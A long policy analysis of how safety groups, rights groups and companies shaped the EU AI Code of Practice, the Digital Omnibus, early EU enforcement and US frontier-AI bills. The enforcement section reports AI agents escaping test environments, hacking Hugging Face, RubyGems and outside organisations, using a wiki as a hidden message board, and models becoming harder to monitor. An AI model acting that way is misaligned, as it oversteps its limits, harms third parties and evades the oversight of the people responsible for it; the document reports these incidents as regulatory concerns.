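The AI Office appointed the 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance for the most capable models. Safety research was well represented among the experts. Yoshua Bengio chaired the technical safeguards group, Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center in Berlin was a vice-chair of the same group, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the governance group. The experts served independently of their organisations, but several of these drafters already took severe risks seriously.

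The drafters worked quickly. A first consultation brought in 427 submissions. The Commission published a first draft on 14 November 2024, gave participants two weeks to comment and received 354 responses. It published a second draft on 19 December, a third on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated who had access to the drafters during this time. They interviewed participants, some anonymously, and analysed lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft sent to member states. About 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Companies that build models also attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, were nearly half of those listed for these workshops.

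The other 350 or so organisations could not attend them. Sources told the investigators that these organisations did not receive the minutes either, despite a commitment to share them. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, though they could react with emojis. Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, said officials told the groups at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

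Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson rejected the criticism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own documents, since the opening statement of the second draft lists "provider workshops" as part of the process, separately from the working group meetings.

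Google made the opposite complaint at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but many participants who cannot speak may have less effect than a few who can question the chairs directly.

There was also a practical case for separate workshops, since developers would have to carry out the measures and knew most about what was feasible. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society, but the Office did so while giving developers direct access. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some observers praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical demands a barrier.

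The investigation is strong evidence of unequal access. It is weaker evidence of influence, because the investigators do not say how many people they interviewed and published it before the final text came out. They also found that Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, which the Commission had hired to support the drafting, had business ties to AI companies. Sources said these contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The investigators gave no example of a distorted summary, but a small group that could not speak in meetings depended heavily on its written comments. The two organisations took their complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

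### Two provisions through four texts

Two provisions mattered a great deal to outside groups. One determined whether independent experts had to examine a model before its release, and the other listed the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess.

| Text | External evaluation before release | Risks every signatory must assess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | "Sufficient independent expert testing", with the conditions still open | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
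| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Harder for providers to exempt themselves | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; loss of control; manipulation |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Required for each systemic risk, with two exemptions | The same four as in the third draft |

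### Independent external evaluation

The Act mentions independent external testing as an option but does not require it. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the experts proposed that developers ensure such testing before deployment, for example by the AI Office or "appropriate third-party evaluators". They asked respondents when outside assessment would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and who would count as an appropriate evaluator in such a young industry.

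The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained much more detail. A developer needed external assessors for a particular risk only if one of two conditions applied:

- It could not provide enough evidence that its model posed no additional risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment involved national security secrets.

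Under these conditions, a company releasing a slightly improved version of an existing model could usually rely on its own staff, but a company whose model was the first to carry out a complex cyberattack unaided would have to look for an outside assessor. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified one, it could still assess the model itself and explain why.

The drafters published their reasons for this change, so it is one of the better-documented cases of influence on the Code. Providers had objected that few qualified assessors existed, that the work might be onerous, and that external assessment could become a system of prior approval. Other stakeholders wanted mandatory testing before deployment. The drafters wrote that they had responded to these concerns by specifying when an assessment was appropriate. They added that a developer would have to provide the results only at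 deployment and could disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

The drafters explained why they changed the text, which in Collier's terms comes close to smoking-gun evidence that engagement shaped it. But drafters who hope that companies will sign a voluntary code have an incentive to show that they listened. They also attributed the demands to "providers" and "other stakeholders" without naming organisations, so no single group can claim the credit. All sides had asked for a clearer definition of a suitable assessor, and the draft supplied one that covered expertise in the risk, technical skill, information security and independence from the developer.

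Testing after release was less contentious. Few respondents had objected to it in the first draft, and the drafters added a "safe harbour" to the second to protect outside researchers who tested models in good faith. The second draft also suggested a target for developers to grant access within 30 days of a request.

Companies kept lobbying over testing before release. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that mandatory third-party assessments contradicted the Act and could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. Yet the code's third draft made it slightly harder for providers to exclude themselves from external assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed these changes. Industry bodies called the assessment requirement burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter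 and May.

The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires qualified external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, or if it looked for evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. These exemptions are close to the conditions in the second draft, so developers kept most of the flexibility they had gained there. External testing is still a requirement, as safety groups wanted, although several companies had asked for it to be entirely voluntary.

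External evaluation may have survived partly because safety groups kept demanding it. Companies may also have cared more about other parts of the Code. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The copyright rules did move in the companies' favour. The third draft replaced a duty to carry out due diligence on other people's datasets with a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about them.

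Some safety organisations also stood to gain from the Code. Evaluators such as Apollo Research could expect more work if it required outside testing. That does not make the requirement a bad idea, and the companies that would have to accept the testing also had an interest in the outcome.

### The list of systemic risks

Large-scale discrimination was on the mandatory list of risks in the first two drafts. In the third, the drafters moved it to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". The appendix also listed risks to privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

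Corporate Europe Observatory attributes this to lobbying. Google and Microsoft both argued in their papers, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should become an optional risk. The wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated. It does not show that the drafters acted on their request, although the request came before the change.

The drafters may have reached the same result by reading the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. The second draft, to which Google and Microsoft were responding, already included this criterion and a preference for risks that developers could assess at the level of the model. On this account, the companies asked for a result that the drafters' own criteria already supported, though their request could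 still have helped.

The first draft already contained a version of the split between mandatory and optional risks, although the investigators wrote that the second draft introduced it. Under the first draft, signatories "may" identify further systemic risks, such as large-scale privacy infringements. Under the second, they had to consider risks to infrastructure, fundamental rights and much else when looking for additional systemic risks. The second draft was therefore stricter than the first on most rights issues, and the third partly reversed this.

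Rights groups and some safety groups protested together in *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. The signatories included the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and CDT Europe, as well as The Future Society and Pour Demain. This alliance was broader than the one behind the April 2026 letter on the Advisory Forum.

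The signatories replied to three arguments for the change. The first was that the Code should build on companies' existing safety frameworks to make compliance easy. They answered that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The second was that these harms arise when a business builds a product on a model, so that business should deal with them. The signatories pointed out that bias can enter during training and then pass to many products. The third relied on a narrow reading of the Act's definition of systemic risk, under which a risk must result from a model's high-impact capabilities. The signatories rejected that reading.

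The Act's lead negotiators from Parliament and the Spanish presidency had supported them on that last point, writing to Virkkunen on 25 March 2025 that treating these risks as optional was never the intention. The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators meant, but it is less decisive about what the law requires. Courts interpret the adopted text, and its definition refers to high-impact capabilities.

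The final text partly addressed the protest. Every signatory must now follow a structured process to identify systemic risks, and must consider risks to fundamental rights as part of it. But the four risks that signatories must always assess did not change. A developer that considers discrimination and concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind need not assess it further. Van der Geest had raised this problem about the third draft, objecting that developers would decide for themselves which risks were foreseeable.

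The protest may have led to the stronger identification process. The negotiators' letter probably mattered more than the non-profits' letter, because Virkkunen needed Parliament's goodwill. But the drafters had promised further improvements before either letter, and there is no public explanation of the final change comparable to the notes in the second draft.

### Why safety groups and rights groups saw different results

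The final list was close to what a group mainly worried about catastrophic risks would have written. It covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the chapter gave outsiders a role in testing for all of them. Discrimination, the focus of other groups, was a mandatory risk in December 2024 but no longer in July 2025.

Safety groups and rights groups also differ about where regulation does most good. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the best time to find out is before release, and its developer is in the best position to act. Discrimination often depends on how an employer or a welfare office uses a system, and other parts of the AI Act and EU equality law already cover some of those uses. Rights groups accept this but argue that relying on rules about use puts the burden on organisations that cannot see how a model was trained. A small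 company that buys access to a biased model may be unable to correct it.

The companies' existing safety frameworks helped the safety groups. METR says many of these frameworks build on its own scheme, and they concentrate on severe risks. If the drafters adopted the companies' list to make compliance easier, they also adopted priorities that safety organisations had promoted for years. Rights groups had no comparable influence on company practice, so an argument from existing practice worked against them.

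Even so, safety groups lost several things they valued. The first draft required developers to send their safety reports to the AI Office before placing a new model on the market. The second draft dropped this requirement, and in their notes the drafters link the change to companies' fear of prior approval. Soder and Prović found that under the final text, a developer submits its report when the model is released or shortly afterwards. The Office may therefore not learn of a serious weakness until the public can use the model.

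Protection for whistleblowers shrank too. The second draft set out the reporting channels and protection against retaliation that companies with more than 50 employees should provide. The final text only refers to the EU's whistleblower directive. According to Soder and Prović, the directive probably would not protect employees in the United States, where leading American developers employ most of the people who could report a danger.

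Not all safety groups considered the process a success. Shortly before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, which had taken part in the drafting and therefore had an interest in the outcome. They published no documents to support the claim, but if they were right, nobody outside those companies and the Commission could comment on the last changes before the text was final.

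### Signatures

The drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies at any one time, so a few refusals could make the Code look like a failure. Companies knew this, and Meta announced in February 2025, before the third draft existed, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU had begun to measure the Code's success by its signatures, which gave companies a way to demand concessions. A civil society representative similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

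The US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code in the spring of 2025, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed. This pressure makes it harder to attribute any late concession to the companies alone.

The day after the code's publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. OpenAI and Mistral committed to it within a week. By August, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had signed, as EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025) reports, and so had Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must find another way to show that it complies with the Act, and it may face closer scrutiny.

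These decisions give mixed evidence about whether the concessions were necessary. Meta refused to sign despite them. Google and Microsoft signed even though external evaluation remained in the code, so the drafters may have been freer to refuse concessions than they thought. Or the two companies may have accepted external evaluation because they had won concessions on copyright and discrimination. xAI's choice fits the view that the safety chapter was not the hardest part for every developer to accept.

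On the five-stage scale, the Future of Life Institute's request for a general-purpose chapter reached adoption in a final rule, although the institute's influence on that outcome is unproven. External evaluation also reached adoption when the Commission and the AI Board approved the Code in August 2025, but the Code is voluntary and allows exemptions from such evaluation. The duty to assess discrimination that rights groups sought reached uptake in two drafts, but only a weaker duty to consider discrimination reached adoption.

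## What happened when the EU amended the AI Act and began enforcing it?

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, only three months after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. Its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was meant to make the Act easier to apply. It became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Within a week, groups that had won provisions in the Act or the Code learned whether those provisions had survived, and the Office could begin to apply them.

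### Who asked for what

Companies had called for a delay well before the proposal. On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness. The Commission declined to grant a general grace period at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, made a narrower request in its *Joint Letter*, asking to delay the high-risk duties because the technical standards would not be ready in time.

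Rights groups opposed reopening the Act. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, joined academics and other organisations in opposing any delay in *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025), which had 52 signatories. More than 133 organisations and experts later repeated the objection in Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter written after negotiations had started. By then the Commission, Parliament and the Council had each proposed changes that the signatories considered harmful, so the campaign to keep the Act from being reopened had already failed.

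Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. On 8 April, some thirty digital-rights organisations wrote to negotiators asking them not to change Annex I, the Act's list of products that EU safety law already covers (Agence Europe's *Thirty European organisations call for Annex I of AI Act*). Negotiators hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed about Annex I (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June. The law's title, as given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), mentions an amendment to the EU's machinery regulation that was not in the Commission's proposal. This suggests that machinery makers got some special arrangement, which the thirty organisations had probably hoped to prevent.

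### The delay

| Rules | Original start | Delay the chief executives wanted | Delay that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 24 months | 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 24 months | 12 months, to 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 24 months | None |

The chief executives got half or more of the delay they wanted on high-risk systems and none on general-purpose models. It is less clear whether they caused the delay. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, attribute it to late standards and the late creation of national authorities. The SME Alliance had already cited the late standards, but everyone following the subject knew about them, so the Commission might have proposed a delay even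 if it had received no letters.

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council made those the fixed start dates instead. This gave companies certainty, but it meant rights groups lost the chance of an earlier start.

The rules for general-purpose models kept their original schedule, the result safety organisations had most reason to want, but it is hard to credit those organisations with it. The Commission's reasons for delay did not apply to these rules, because providers already had guidance on compliance in the Code and the AI Office already existed to supervise them. A safety group may have helped to keep a delay out of the proposal, but showing this would require evidence that officials had seriously considered one.

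The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and to systems embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, notes that national authorities remain responsible for some exceptions.

### The new bans

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by an Irish law firm, explains that a provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

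- The provider intends the system to produce such material.
- The system foreseeably and reproducibly produces it without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this.

An image generator that undresses a photographed person in response to a simple prompt would probably fall under the second case if it had no effective filter. Terms of service that forbid this use would probably not be enough. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

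Rights groups had raised these harms in 2025, when the Code's drafters moved them to the list of optional risks. But the Commission left them out of its November proposal, and legislators added the bans in the following months. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, in January 2026, after sexually explicit manipulated images and possible child abuse material appeared there. The investigation concerned X's AI tool, Grok, and used a different law, the Digital Services Act. The scandal is a more likely cause of the bans than the earlier protests, though those protests may have helped legislators agree on a response.

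### The AI Office's powers

The powers over general-purpose models that took effect on 2 August 2026 form a ladder, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out by article:

| Article | Power | What the Commission can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Request for information | Demand documents and answers about compliance |
| 92 | Model evaluation | Test a model itself or have others test it, and demand access |
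| 93 | Corrective measures | Require a provider to comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, so the threat of a fine supports the earlier steps. It will usually hold a structured dialogue with the provider before ordering measures under Article 93. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

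The Commission was still preparing to use the second power in autumn 2026. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing models. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (MLex) reports that draft procedural rules would let it inspect a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

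### The first requests

The AI Office sent AI companies its first formal requests for information in the week of 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). A law-firm briefing on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but that date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend.

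The requests came in two sets. One concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies, mainly those that had not published a proper summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The other concerned safety, and Virkkunen described it in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked developers of the most advanced models:

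- how they prevent people, or an AI system, from stealing the model
- how much access they give to external evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor use of the model after release.

Safety groups had made outside evaluation one of their main demands during the drafting of the Code, and regulators were asking about it within weeks of gaining the power to do so. In November, Virkkunen told reporters that the Act obliges providers to use external experts to test very capable models, but that requirement comes from the Code, not the Act's text. The Code is voluntary and has exemptions, so a company that did not sign it could argue that its own testing is enough. There is no public evidence yet that any company changed its testing because of the requests.

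Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the safety requests to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. An official said both companies had told the Commission before the public knew, according to a report carried by Euronext on 31 July.

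More incidents emerged in September. OpenAI confirmed on the 5th that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The timing matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew weeks before the public did. On 11 September researchers published details of an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Asked about the agents that day, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models.

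By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests because it judged the documents they had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the Office sent more questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which models were involved, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained the new questions by saying that the companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

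The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI by 4 December 2026. That day Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open them in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

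A case could depend on whether the Act's research exemption applies. The Act generally does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers told Euronews that it therefore does not cover the escapes. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the companies can reply that they never meant these tests to reach real systems. Bloomberg's sources described another possible argument, that the incidents amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Code's duties could be weakest when a developer is running its newest models, which is when these agents escaped.

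### What prompted the enforcement

No public statement by the Commission links any of these steps to a submission from a safety organisation. The October and November questions concern incidents that the companies disclosed or that journalists and researchers uncovered. The August requests are harder to explain by incidents alone, because they included copyright questions unrelated to escaped agents, and a regulator with new powers would probably have started by asking for information anyway. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), however, presents the requests as a response to the summer's events.

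Safety organisations may still have contributed in ways that are not on the public record. Several safety researchers sit on the Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office, though they serve as individuals. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, and officials could have used its findings, but the Commission has not said that it relied on them. The Commission does not publish all the advice it receives, so a private submission could also have contributed.

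### Calls for tougher enforcement and lighter rules

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by early October the Commission was facing criticism for enforcing the Act slowly and with too few resources. In November The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA wrote to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of government. Two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about computing power and test results, since the strictest duties depend largely on companies' own declarations. The incidents support this second request, because Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their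 own agents were doing.

The letter came too late to have caused any of the requests, as officials had already been pursuing the two companies for weeks. If the Commission opens proceedings this winter, the signatories will still be able to say that they called for them first.

Other groups want the EU to continue in the direction of the Omnibus. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 entrepreneurs and scientists, argues that Europe is competing with a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power. The signatories include Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, and the chief executives of DeepL and ElevenLabs. They want binding cuts to red tape, a single set of company rules across the EU and a large AI budget, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). Their case for cutting red tape is strongest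 for small companies that face several overlapping laws, and weaker for the safety duties on frontier models, which fall on a handful of very large developers. None of the five demands that IO+ lists mentions those duties.

The safety groups claim that enforcement would benefit European companies too. That is plausible where European companies depend on American models or suffer attacks from escaped agents, but a European developer that reaches the frontier would bear the same costs as its American rivals.

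Heads of government do not decide cases under the AI Act, so the safety groups' letter can only affect enforcement indirectly. The leaders' support could still matter to the Commission, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and both companies under scrutiny are American.

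## What has engagement changed in Washington?

In Washington, safety organisations are still trying to get a statute passed, while in Brussels they are trying to get an existing one enforced. They are also trying to stop Congress from passing a law that would leave them worse off. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted no law on frontier models, so none of their requests to it had been adopted in a final rule. But Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws, which was what safety groups wanted, and the leading House bill had moved closer to several of their positions since June.

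### Who decides, and how outsiders reach them

A bill usually starts in a committee of the House of Representatives or the Senate, and the committee's chair decides whether it gets a hearing. Party leaders then largely control whether the full chamber votes on it. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. If the president vetoes a bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto.

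Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Safety groups therefore still need substantial Republican support for any bill that President Trump opposes.

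Outside groups can reach legislators most easily when sponsors publish a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. Hearings are harder to get into because the committee chooses the witnesses. A coalition letter takes little effort and shows party leaders how widely a demand is supported. Groups can also look for a member willing to propose an amendment to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass, such as the annual defence bill. In 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted an amendment on AI security to the Senate's version of that bill. The amendment is printed in the Congressional Record, but submitting an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it.

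AI safety organisations may soon need to approach different people in the House. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own powers. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, would be an obvious contact to add.

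Access to the White House is less predictable. The president can sign an executive order without a vote or a public comment period, so groups depend on officials being willing to meet them. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has no general power to regulate frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sometimes asks for public comments on how it interprets that law.

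### The attempts to block state laws

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Senators discussed a five-year version as a compromise. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

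The opposition had been less united than the vote suggests. About a day earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to the five-year version, which had exemptions for child safety. She then withdrew her support because she thought the exemptions were too weak. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the moratorium. Safety groups, including Encode and the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also campaigned against it.

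The evidence is strongest that child-safety advocates broke the compromise, since the senator who abandoned it cited their concern as a reason. The governors and attorneys general probably mattered too, because they gave Republicans a case for rejecting the moratorium that did not depend on any view about AI risk. Safety groups broadened the coalition, but the moratorium would probably have failed without them.

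Supporters of preemption tried again later that year through the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, but Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes that this attempt also failed. State officials and child-safety groups again opposed it alongside AI safety groups, so this defeat does not help separate their influence either.

Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate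 state laws. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected to federal preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out an agency's reading of the law, and courts can disagree with it. But an order or a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before a court rules. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while challenges from xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided.

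The argument for a single national rule is partly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The association's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers AI laws in general, whereas a company that trains frontier models can probably afford to comply with a handful of state safety laws.

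A safety group could still see reason to support preemption if the federal law were strong enough. Federal duties would apply to a developer wherever it was based, and a federal agency could have expertise that a state lacks. The main disagreement is over what states should give up in return, and for how long.

### One bill in three versions

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. On 19 November, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

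| Provision | Draft, 4 June | Bill, 23 July | Revision outlined 19 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption | State laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | New state duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Only state laws less protective than the federal law |
| Independent verification | Licensed auditors check developers with over $500 million in revenue every six months | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed assessors for the very largest | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |
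| Emergency powers | None, though attorneys general can seek injunctions | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model | No change reported |
| Whistleblower protection | Ban on retaliation, with reinstatement and double back pay | None | No change reported |
| Recursive self-improvement | No specific duty | No specific duty | Disclosure and audit duties |

The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the June preemption clause as "federalization" of state laws on model development. States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the line between development and use can be hard to draw. For example, a state could probably have kept a rule on how companies offer chatbots to children, but perhaps not one that required companies to train the chatbots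 differently.

The July bill limited preemption to three subjects, but these are the core of the state frontier laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as examples of the clause's targets and mentions no expiry date for preemption. The June clause would have lapsed after three years, so safety groups may have gained less than the narrower wording suggests.

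The November revision turns the federal rules into a floor that state laws can exceed. For example, the June draft gave a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while the New York and Illinois laws set a limit of 72 hours. Under the June draft, New York and Illinois would have lost their shorter deadline for as long as preemption lasted, but under the revision they would probably keep it. The outcome would be less clear for a state law that had a shorter deadline but covered fewer kinds of incident, because someone would have to decide whether it was more protective overall.

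#### Independent verification

The June draft required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", a private auditor that CAISI would approve. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was adequate. Under the July bill, all "large" developers need a yearly compliance audit, but only "very large" ones need a licensed organisation to assess whether their safety measures are adequate. To count as very large, a developer must have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

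A developer with $3 billion in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending would have faced both checks under the June version, but would face only the compliance audit under the July bill. If its framework allowed a dangerous practice, it could pass that audit by following the framework. The July bill partly makes up for this by giving the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for all large developers' frameworks.

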